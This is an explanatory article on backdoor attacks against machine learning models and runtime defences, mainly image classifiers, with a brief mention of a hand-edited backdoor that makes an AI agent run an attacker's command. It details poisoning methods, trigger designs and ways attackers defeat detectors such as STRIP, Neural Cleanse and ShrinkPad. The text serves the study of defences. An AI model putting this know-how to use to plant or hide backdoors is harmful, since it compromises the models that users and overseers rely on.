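# Backdoor attacks and runtime defences, and whether a black-box defence can be universal

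## What a backdoor is and what a runtime defender can see

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has put into a machine learning model. The model answers ordinary inputs normally, but when an input carries a certain pattern or change, called the trigger, it gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. In a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, that answer is called the target label. Research on these attacks grew rapidly from 2017, mostly with image classifiers, and defences followed within a year. *SoK*, a review by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), analyses 183 papers on defences from 2018 to 2025. Some of those defences clean the training data and others repair the finished model. A runtime defence works on each input as it reaches a model already in use. How much it can do is least clear when the defender can only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

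### How an attacker plants a backdoor

A classifier that reads road signs might learn from several thousand correctly labelled photographs. An attacker with access to the photographs could copy some of the stop signs, paste a small yellow square onto each copy, label the copies "speed limit" and add them to the training set. This is data poisoning, and the poisoned share of the training set is the poisoning rate. The attacker doesn't need to change the training code. Because training lowers the model's error over all the examples, the model learns both to read ordinary signs correctly and to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. In a stealthier variant, clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the images but leaves every label correct, so someone checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

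An attacker who controls the training has more freedom and can rewrite the training objective, train a second network to draw the triggers, or set the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) by hand. Microsoft researchers used the last method to repurpose fewer than 10 rarely active neurons in an AI agent's model, without retraining, so that a trigger such as a change of date made the agent run an attacker's command. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, adds that the company has not seen real attackers use the method.

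A buyer who tests the road-sign model will measure its accuracy on photographs kept back from training. None of them shows a yellow square, so the hidden rule never fires and the score looks normal. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran this attack in *BadNets*. Their backdoored model scored 89.3% on clean signs, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, and classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. A bigger test set would have exposed the backdoor only if it happened to contain the trigger, and the tester does not know what the trigger looks like. A malware scan would not find the backdoor either, because the file contains no malicious code. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

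Backdoors matter more as fewer organisations train their own models and more download or rent models that somebody else trained. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) argues that this tilts the costs in the attacker's favour, since a single compromised model can reach many users. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Airbnb uses such models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency report. The committees' concerns go well beyond backdoors, but they also found that these models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations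 may not detect, and a backdoor would be one such difference.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can at least inspect them, unlike someone who rents the model through a web interface. Customers of a product built on a downloaded model may be no better off than renters because, as the House Homeland Security Committee warns, companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

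### Auditing the model or checking the input

Without a triggered input, a model auditor tries to decide whether a model has a backdoor. A runtime defender has to decide whether a particular input carries a trigger. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) calls the first problem model backdoor detection and the second sample backdoor detection. Results on one do not automatically apply to the other.

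Audits usually need the weights and something to compare them with. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an audit that scores how unusual a model's weight changes are and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the highest among a set of clean models. It flagged every backdoored model in the study, but also two clean ones, at 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Those two were unusual only in being trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the step size in training). Rescaling the weight changes before the comparison removed both false alarms and kept the detections. Still, the false alarms show how much an audit can depend on knowing what a normal model from the same training recipe looks like. Pogorelec reports that reliably detecting the edited neurons also required the original weights. Comparing against those weights catches tampering after release,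 but not a backdoor planted by the developer, because the original weights already contain it.

The runtime defender has an advantage because a backdoor does nothing until somebody presents the trigger, so an attacker can't use it without showing the defender the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the runtime problem because earlier work had proved that some backdoors are undetectable when the defender must judge the model without being given a particular input. The defender in that paper can read the whole model, which most runtime defenders in practice cannot. The runtime defender also has to judge every input, and do so quickly. A false alarm in an audit leads to one discarded model, but a runtime defender with even a small error rate will keep making errors as inputs arrive.

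### How much the defender can see

Label-only access gives the defender the least information. The defender sends in a photograph and gets back only a label, such as "stop" or "speed limit". *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector designed for this setting. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on speech models, describes label-only access as the standard interface of commercial prediction services. A defender can still learn something from labels by altering the input in various ways and watching whether the label changes.

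Class probabilities give the defender more information per query than labels alone. Suppose slightly blurring an image lowers the model's confidence in "stop" from 99% to 70%. A defender who sees only labels gets "stop" both times, and needs more queries with heavier blur to find out how close the prediction is to changing.

A defender with any kind of access to the model may also have a few clean samples, which are inputs trusted to be free of triggers. The defender can use them to measure how the model reacts to normal inputs and set a threshold for an abnormal reaction. Some detectors also mix them with the suspect input. A defender with the full weights can inspect the model's internal activations, the intermediate values its layers compute for an input, which are not included in the final label.

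White-box usually means access to the weights, black-box means queries alone, and grey-box covers whatever lies between, but researchers disagree on where the lines run. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, count a defender with clean validation samples as grey-box. Abad and colleagues assume a clean set under every threat model, including black-box, and call that standard. Wang and colleagues describe their detector as fully black-box although it needs benign recordings for reference. So when two "black-box" defences are compared, one may have trusted data and the other none. In the plain sense, black-box access means that the defender sees no weights, activations or training data. Whether the defender has clean samples has to be stated separately.

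### Fixed triggers and triggers computed from the input

The yellow square is an input-agnostic trigger: the same square works on any stop sign. For images there is a standard way to write this down. Let x be the clean image, p a pattern and m a mask that says, pixel by pixel, how much of the pattern to blend in. The triggered image is

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. An input-agnostic attack uses one m and one p for every image.

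An input-aware trigger depends on the image it is added to. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, define it as a trigger t = g(x), where g is a function the attacker has built, usually a neural network. This definition also covers a fixed trigger, since a g that returns the yellow square every time is still a function of x. Their strict form therefore adds two conditions. First, the difference between the triggers for two images must stay above some fixed multiple of the difference between the images. Second, a trigger made for one image must fail on any other, so that the model still gives the other image its correct label. The second condition causes defenders the most trouble, because it should defeat a natural way to confirm a suspicion, which is to cut out the odd-looking patch, paste it onto clean images and check whether the model labels them all as speed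 limits.

Other writers use "static" or "sample-agnostic" for the fixed kind and "dynamic" or "sample-specific" for the other.

### Measuring a defence

A runtime defender can respond to a suspect input with detection or purification. Detection means flagging the input so that the system can reject it. Purification means altering the input so that any trigger stops working and the model gives the correct answer.

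The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. A purifier should lower the attack success rate without changing clean accuracy, and it should also restore the right answer on triggered inputs. If it smears half the sign along with the yellow square and the model answers "warning", the attack has failed but the car still does not stop. For this reason, *BDFirewall* (2025), which presents a black-box purifier, also reports accuracy on triggered inputs. Clean accuracy must be measured with the purifier running, because a defender who does not know which inputs carry triggers may alter all of them.

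A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Many papers report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

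A detector can score very well on these measures and still be impractical, because triggered inputs would be rare in most deployments. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 carry a trigger, and the detector catches 95% of triggered inputs with a 5% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
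| Total | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of the detector's 50,090 alarms, 95 (0.19%) are right, so a reviewer would go through about 527 alarms for each real attack. On a test set where half the inputs carried triggers, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right when triggers are rare, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one clean input in 10,500, with no loss of detections.

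The example is realistic. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 97.92% (0.979 on the scale above) for their speech detector, well above competing detectors, and an equal error rate of 4.54%. At that setting, the detector misses 4.54% of triggered recordings and wrongly flags 4.54% of clean ones, so a million clean inputs would produce 45,400 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. The AUROC gives little indication of how many more, because it averages over all thresholds and the defender cares about the very strict ones.

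The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. A 5% false alarm rate may be tolerable if the system responds by also asking the user for a password, but not if the system is a car that has to read a road sign. The model also likely has no backdoor, in which case every alarm is false. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defence papers test only on backdoored models and don't report the false positive rate on clean ones.

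Purifiers don't produce a flood of alarms, but the rarity of triggered inputs is still a problem for them. If purifying every input lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point, the defender gets 9,999 more clean inputs wrong to rescue at most 100 triggered ones. That can still be a good trade if a successful attack is catastrophic and an ordinary mistake does little harm.

### Three meanings of "universal"

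Researchers often call a defence universal, and the word covers claims of very different size. (It also turns up in front of "trigger", where Liu and colleagues mean an input-agnostic one.)

The narrowest claim is that the defence worked on the attacks its designers tried. Wang and colleagues list 11 detectors in a table with a column headed "Universal", which they define as making no assumption about the type of trigger or the attack strategy. This definition describes how a detector is designed, while the evidence that their own design works comes from seven attacks on speech models. The evidence for *BDFirewall* comes from 11 attacks on image models. Other attacks might behave differently, and the test conditions are often easy. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tried on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and almost none against an adaptive attacker,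 who knows the defence and designs the backdoor around it.

A larger claim is that a defence handles both input-agnostic and input-aware triggers. Experiments can support this claim reasonably well if they include several attacks of each kind, with at least one input-aware attack in the strict form, where a trigger fails on every image but its own. The claim covers attacks that people have already built in these two families and leaves out whatever an adaptive attacker might build next.

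The strongest claim of universality is that a defence works against every possible attacker. Pichler and colleagues use "universal" in this sense, for a detector that works without knowledge of the adversary. A single successful attack would refute such a claim, but no number of experiments could establish it, so the argument has to rely on proofs. Pichler and colleagues prove that such detection is impossible unless the set of possible data points is very small. They add that detection may still work in specific scenarios, so the theorem does not rule out a defence that stops both kinds of trigger as attackers make them today.

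## Fixed triggers and the first runtime tests, 2017–2020

The first backdoor attacks on neural networks used input-agnostic triggers, which are easy to make and work on any image. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built several runtime defences, most of which test for a trigger that works on any image. Some of these defences only need to query the model, while others need access to its internals.

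### Pasted and blended triggers

Before testing their attack on road signs, Gu and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where clean digits are always dark. In the mask formula given earlier, m is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

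In a second version, the all-to-all attack, the trigger made the model read each digit as one higher, so a 3 became a 4. It worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The trigger was the same for every image, but the wrong answer depended on the digit shown, which later made the attack harder for detectors to catch.

The road-sign attack also worked on a real sign. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor partly survived when they reused the model and retrained its last layers on Swedish signs. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

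An attacker who controls the whole training process, as in that work, has a lot of power. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker much less. Theirs is an insider who can slip a few images into the training set of a face recognition system, without seeing the rest of the data or knowing the model. To keep those images inconspicuous, they blended the trigger into the whole picture:

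x̂ = α · p + (1 − α) · x

Here p is a pattern as large as the photograph and α is the blend ratio, so this is the mask formula with m set to α at every pixel. One pattern was a Hello Kitty cartoon and another was random noise, which is harder to notice at the same α.

The attacker can use a faint trigger in training and a stronger one later, so somebody checking the training data would see only the faint version. Chen and colleagues added 115 poisoned images, with noise blended in at α = 0.2, to a training set drawn from about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. Photographs with the trigger at the same strength then fooled the model 53.74% of the time, and those with the trigger at α = 0.5 fooled it 97.43% of the time.

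An attacker cannot blend noise into their own face in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses as triggers, with the mask set to 0 outside the glasses. With digitally added purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%. Real sunglasses were less reliable. Two of five volunteers fooled the model in every photograph with 40 poisoned images, while the other three still failed in some photographs with 200. Wearing a different pair never activated the backdoor.

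### STRIP and the entropy test

The early runtime papers often compared their methods with Neural Cleanse (2019), an audit that looks for backdoors by searching for the smallest change that would make the model assign a given label to every input. It repeats the search for each label and flags a possible backdoor if one label needs a far smaller change than the rest. The search uses the model's gradients (how much its outputs shift when the input shifts slightly), so it needs white-box access.

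A runtime defender can skip the search, because an attacker who uses the backdoor has to send in the trigger. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed to damage each incoming image heavily and see whether the model's answer survives. A clean picture of an 8 that somebody has blended with a 5 should confuse a digit classifier. If the 8 carries a trigger for "7", the model should go on answering "7" whatever digit the defender blends in. The procedure has four steps:

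1. Make N copies of the incoming image, and blend each with a different, randomly chosen clean image.
2. Send all the copies to the model and record the class probabilities for each.
3. Compute the entropy of each answer, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and average it over the copies.
4. Flag the image if the average falls below a threshold.

For copy n, with probability yᵢ for class i, the entropy in bits is

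Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and the score for the image is H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ.

If a ten-class classifier is completely uncertain about a copy, it gives each class a probability of 0.1, and the entropy is at its maximum of −10 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits. If it gives one class 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine, the entropy is about 0.11 bits, with about 0.014 from the main class and 0.098 from the other nine together. Every copy of a triggered image should have an entropy near the bottom of this range.

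Gao and colleagues explain that the test works because copies of a clean 8 get different labels, while copies of a triggered 8 all get the same one. But the formula averages how unsure the model is about each copy, not how much the labels vary. Four copies labelled 5, 3, 0 and 7, each with 99% confidence, would average 0.11 bits, the same as four copies all labelled 7 with that confidence. The test still works because blended photographs usually leave a model unsure. A defender who sees only labels can't compute this score, but could count how often the copies agree, which is closer to Gao and colleagues' explanation.

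The defender needs clean samples but no triggered ones to set the threshold. They score the clean samples in the same way, treat the scores as a normal distribution and pick an acceptable false positive rate. For a 1% rate, the threshold lies about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Gao and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), with 100 copies per image.

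| Data and trigger | Mean entropy of clean images (bits) | Threshold for 1% false positives | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart shape | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper summarises these results as missing fewer than 1% of triggered inputs at a 1% false positive rate. That holds on average, but not for the square trigger on MNIST. The gap in the formula also shows on MNIST, because the model is fairly confident even about blended digits. Clean images therefore score low, which leaves little room below them for a threshold.

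Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. With no misses in 2,000, the true miss rate is probably below about 0.15%, which is a strong result against these triggers. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, every clean image scored higher than every triggered one, so a threshold between the two groups would have produced no misses and no false alarms in the test. The false alarm rate is still harder to judge, because 2,000 clean images are too few to show whether a detector could get down to one false alarm in 10,500, the rate at which half the alarms were real in the earlier example of rare attacks.

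STRIP adds little time for someone who runs the model. On GTSRB, ten copies of each input were enough, and they added about 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds. A customer who pays per query would pay eleven times as much to classify each input.

STRIP also coped with very large and very faint triggers. It detected a Hello Kitty trigger that covered the whole image at 70% transparency, and it missed a smaller trigger at 90% transparency only 0.10% of the time. It failed when Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger worked mainly on certain classes. The trigger made the model classify images from seven classes, from airplanes to frogs, as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but it worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of triggered images still looked different from those of clean ones, but a defender who had never seen a triggered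 image wouldn't know where to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against such source-specific triggers.

Gao and colleagues then designed an attack on their own entropy score. They blended triggered training images with clean ones and gave the blends random labels, which trained the model to give uncertain predictions on the blended copies that STRIP makes. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of triggered and clean images became similar. But the training also raised the entropy of clean images above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum, which a defender who looked at the clean samples would notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a training method that avoided this giveaway. It kept the entropies of clean and triggered images nearly identical, before and after the attack, while the backdoor worked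 on 95.16% of triggered images. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that STRIP flagged none of the triggered images from a different kind of attack, although that test covered only 20 images from one class.

### Looking for the patch

Unlike STRIP, another group of defences tries to locate the trigger. They assume that a small patch that determines the model's answer should stand out.

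*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to draw a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a given label. On a face with a trigger, the heatmap may cover both the trigger and the face, so SentiNet also draws heatmaps for other labels that fit parts of the picture and subtracts them. It cuts out the remaining region, pastes it onto 100 clean images and counts how many take on the suspect image's label.

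A large region could cause mistakes just by hiding whatever is underneath. As a control, SentiNet fills the same region with random noise, pastes it onto the clean images and records the model's confidence. If the model remains confident under the noise but changes its answer under the real cut-out, the cut-out probably contains a trigger. The defender uses clean images to learn what is normal for both measurements, so SentiNet doesn't need examples of attacks.

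On a face recognition model with a backdoor, SentiNet caught 99.2% of the successful attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. On the road-sign model that Gu and colleagues had released, it caught 85.0% and wrongly flagged 13.1% of clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues attributed the weaker result to the coarse heatmaps that this type of network produces. The road-sign result is more worrying because a heatmap defence has to work on whatever network the user has.

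SentiNet also needs the model's internals, since Grad-CAM computes gradients in the network's last layers, but Gao and colleagues list it as black-box in their comparison. They also point out that it is weak against large triggers, because pasting a large trigger hides most of the clean image, and pasting noise instead as a control also causes many errors.

NEO needs only queries to the model, not access to its internals. *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) presents NEO as a framework that detects triggered inputs and recovers the correct prediction. It covers part of the image with a block in the image's dominant colour, which *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning* (2022) calls a trigger-blocker. If the block hides the trigger, the model's prediction changes back to the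 correct one. The defender has to try enough positions to hit the trigger, and no single position hides a trigger spread over the whole image.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) purifies inputs for systems, such as cars, that cannot simply reject them. It uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential region of every incoming image, replaces that region with a plain grey box, and then fills in what was probably there using the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network learns to produce images while others learn to tell them from real ones. The GAN trains on clean images and does not need their labels. Removing the region without repainting it lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

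Doan and colleagues set Februus to remove the largest region of the image that kept the loss of accuracy on clean test images below 2%. With that setting, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 0.25% on four datasets. The German road-sign model correctly classified 96.64% of triggered signs after purification, close to its 96.78% accuracy on clean signs without the defence.

Februus lowered accuracy on clean signs from 96.78% to 95.13%, probably because a clean sign has no trigger for the heatmap to highlight, so Februus removes and repaints part of the sign itself. Repainting also worked less well with large triggers. When a Post-it trigger covered a quarter of the image, Februus still blocked most attacks, but accuracy on the repaired images dropped to 80.61%.

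The source-specific trigger that had defeated STRIP also withstood Februus better than other triggers did. In a face recognition model where the trigger worked only on 50 of 170 people, Februus cut its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) later re-implemented Februus and found that its performance depended greatly on the layer that supplies the heatmap and on the threshold for removal. The re-test used a standard repair function in place of the GAN, so it is better evidence of the heatmap stage's sensitivity than of the full system's performance.

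### Moving the trigger

Some attacks could be disrupted without finding the trigger. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 model with a 3 × 3 pixel square fixed in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test images cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%, because the model had learned the pattern at a particular position. Dimming the square also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening it made no difference.

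A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move everything in the image at once. One method flips the image from left to right. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels and adds a black border of random width on each side. Shrinking a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image by four pixels makes it 28 × 28, which can fit in 25 positions within the original frame. The object is still recognisable, but the trigger is smaller and almost always in a different place.

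ShrinkPad needs one query per input and no clean samples, gradients or class probabilities, which makes it the least demanding defence of the period. Li and colleagues tested it against the pasted square, a blended square and a clean-label attack. They also trained a tougher version of each attack by randomly flipping, shrinking and padding the poisoned images during training. The attack success rates on VGG-19, a common type of image classifier, were as follows.

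| Attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Pasted square, tougher version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended square | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended square, tougher version | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label, tougher version | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

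Flipping the image did not stop the clean-label attack, because its trigger was symmetrical. Shrinking the image by four pixels stopped all three ordinary attacks but lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6% on the model with the pasted square. It had almost no effect on the tougher versions of the attacks. The paper that introduced ShrinkPad therefore also showed how to defeat it. The attacker only has to guess that the defender will move the image somehow, without knowing the exact shift.

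These results also help explain why the Post-it note worked on a real stop sign. When Li and colleagues photographed printed CIFAR-10 images with the square on them, the ordinary backdoor failed and the tougher one succeeded. Gu and colleagues' training photographs showed signs at many sizes and angles, and the triggers varied with them, so their model had in effect already received the tougher training. The fragility that ShrinkPad exploits therefore comes from training with the trigger in one fixed place, which an attacker who wants to fool a camera has to avoid anyway.

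### A trigger that works on any image

ShrinkPad relies on the trigger's position, and Februus on its being a compact region that dominates the heatmap. STRIP and SentiNet rely more directly on the trigger working on any image. STRIP changes the image around the trigger and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, while SentiNet pastes the trigger onto other images and checks whether it works there. Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as turning the attacker's main strength, a trigger that works on any image, into a weakness.

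The source-specific trigger already partly violated this assumption, since it worked on some classes and mostly failed on others. Gao and colleagues also considered attacks specific to a single input, but expected little interest in them. An attacker willing to compute a separate change for every image can fool an ordinary model with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead it, and doesn't need to plant a backdoor. In 2020 Nguyen and Tran built a backdoor with input-specific triggers, which stop working when a defender moves them to another image.

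## Triggers that change with the input, 2020–2022

The first triggers that varied from image to image were random. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) filled a patch with random pixel values, placed it at a position picked at random from a chosen set, and trained the model to give the target label whenever such a patch appeared. In a second version, a neural network turned random noise into patches. The backdoored CIFAR-10 models were about 92% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.4% for a model without a backdoor, and the triggers almost always produced the target label.

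With a fixed trigger, a defender who catches one triggered image can cut out the patch and use it to retrain the model. Random patches make that harder, because the next patch will look different. But each patch still works on any image, so a defender can still test it by pasting it onto clean images, as SentiNet does. That test fails against the input-aware attack that Nguyen and Tran published later in 2020, because each trigger works only on the image it was generated for.

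### A trigger for one image only

The attack needs two neural networks. The first is the classifier f, which the victim will use. The second is a generator g, which the attacker keeps. The generator takes a clean image x and produces a trigger g(x), which the attacker adds to the image with the mask formula. Let B(x, t) be the image x with the trigger t added. Nguyen and Tran write the two conditions of the strict form as follows, for any two different images xᵢ and xⱼ, where yᵢ is the correct label of xᵢ:

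- Diversity: ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > ε, for some fixed ε above zero.
- Non-reusability: f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ.

The double bars measure the size of a difference over all pixels. Diversity prevents the generator from producing nearly the same trigger for every image. In the second condition, image i contains the trigger made for image j.

To train both networks, the attacker pairs each training image x with another image x′, chosen at random, and then does one of three things:

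1. With probability 0.8, leave x as it is and train the classifier to give the correct label.
2. With probability 0.1, add the trigger made for x and train the classifier to give the target label.
3. With probability 0.1, add the trigger made for x′ to x and train the classifier to give the correct label for x.

Nguyen and Tran call the third option the cross-trigger mode. The full training objective adds a diversity loss to the usual classification loss:

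L = L_classification + λ · ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The fraction is the reciprocal of the diversity ratio, so training lowers it by making the two triggers more different. Nguyen and Tran set the weight λ to 1 and trained the two networks together for about 600 passes over the data. The models scored as follows on test images.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Correct answers with swapped triggers |
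|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

On CIFAR-10, triggers worked 99.32% of the time on the images they were made for. With a trigger made for another image, the model was wrong 11.84% of the time, so at most that share of swapped triggers can have produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Some of those errors would have happened without any trigger. The trained model only approximates the formal condition, which allows no exceptions. Using the cross-trigger mode more often during training raised accuracy with swapped triggers from 80% to 93%.

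Nguyen and Tran also trained CIFAR-10 models without some of these parts. Removing the cross-trigger mode left clean accuracy and attack success unchanged, but accuracy on images carrying another image's trigger fell to around 10%. A ten-class model that labelled every image an airplane, the target label, would also score 10%, so nearly every trigger now worked on every image. Neural Cleanse, which searches for one small pattern that changes every image's label, easily detected this model's backdoor. The model's anomaly index was 9.43, and anything above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

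When they dropped the diversity loss instead, the generator produced the same trigger for every image. The classifier then had to give both the correct label and the target label to the same triggered image, and every score stuck at 10%. When they dropped both parts, the result was an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor. To defeat a defender who moves triggers between images, the attacker therefore has to vary the triggers and also train the model to ignore a trigger on the wrong image.

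### Why blending no longer exposes the trigger

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a cat so that the model classifies it as an airplane. If the trigger is fixed, the model still predicts "airplane" when STRIP blends in other images. An input-aware trigger is made for one specific image, and blending in a truck changes that image. The trigger no longer matches, and the cross-trigger mode has trained the model to ignore mismatched triggers. The model therefore makes the low-confidence prediction that a mixture of a cat and a truck usually produces, and a different one when STRIP blends in a horse.

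In Nguyen and Tran's test, triggered and clean images had much the same range of entropies on all three datasets, so STRIP had no useful threshold for separating them. Neural Cleanse also classified all three models as clean, because no single small pattern activates the backdoor on every image.

In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) later trained 200 backdoored models for each attack and dataset, and adapted STRIP to judge whole models instead of single inputs. On CIFAR-10, the adapted STRIP flagged 97.93% of the models with a fixed patch but only 10.00% of those with input-aware triggers, while wrongly flagging 6.30% of clean models. On GTSRB, its detection rate was 96.62% for the fixed patch and zero for input-aware triggers.

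Neural Cleanse detected none of the input-aware models on CIFAR-10, but it also detected only 8.17% of the fixed-patch models, so its failure there has little to do with input-aware triggers. Zhang and colleagues' own white-box audit detected every input-aware model on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 3.65%. The backdoor leaves traces inside the model, but a defender limited to queries can't inspect them.

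Heatmaps helped no more than blending did. On the input-aware models, the area that Grad-CAM highlighted spread over the image. Nguyen and Tran explain that the model has to compare the trigger with the rest of the image, so both are important. SentiNet and Februus therefore have no compact region to cut out, and SentiNet's pasting test would also fail.

The trigger is much less sensitive to changes that leave the picture recognisably the same. Nguyen and Tran smoothed CIFAR-10 images or reduced the number of colour levels before classifying them.

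| Change to the image | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 99.32% |
| Smoothing, 3 × 3 pixels | 69.30% | 99.61% |
| Smoothing, 5 × 5 pixels | 35.24% | 99.67% |
| Colour reduced to 3 bits | 85.81% | 98.76% |
| Colour reduced to 1 bit | 22.87% | 89.94% |

A defender who tried to remove the trigger by smoothing would lose accuracy on clean images before the attack stopped working. Some of the attack's success might come from the model classifying badly smoothed images as airplanes even without a trigger. But Nguyen and Tran also ran an all-to-all version, where the attack aims to shift each image to the class after its true one. After 3 × 3 smoothing, that attack succeeded on 66.63% of images, while clean accuracy was 68.37%. Smoothing alone would not cause this shift, so the trigger must have survived.

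The attack's main weakness is that people can see its triggers. Nguyen and Tran concede that the triggers look unnatural and leave more realistic ones to future work.

### Invisible triggers and poisoned data

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, hid the trigger in faint noise, and their attack needed no control over training. Their method comes from steganography, the hiding of messages in other data. An encoder network hides a short text, such as the name of the target label, in an image, and a decoder network learns to read the text back. Training the two together makes the encoder leave a readable signal while changing the image as little as possible. The noise depends on the image, so it differs between images even when the text is the same.

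The attacker uses the encoder to hide text in some of the training images, gives those images the target label and hands over the data. The victim trains a classifier in the ordinary way, and the classifier learns to connect the hidden text with the target label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack success rate was 99.5%, and clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% without poisoning. The attack always worked on photographs of 100 celebrities. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough for a success rate above 95% on both datasets.

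Li and colleagues define a sample-specific attack more loosely than Nguyen and Tran define a strict one, requiring only that two different images never get the same trigger. Their definition doesn't cover whether a trigger works on the wrong image, so they tested this separately by adding the noise made for one image to another. The swapped noise still activated the backdoor on 23.3% of ImageNet images and 98.1% of faces. They suggest that faces are similar enough for the noise to carry over. On faces, then, every photograph gets a different trigger, but a trigger made for one photograph almost always works on another, and the early runtime tests relied on triggers carrying over in this way.

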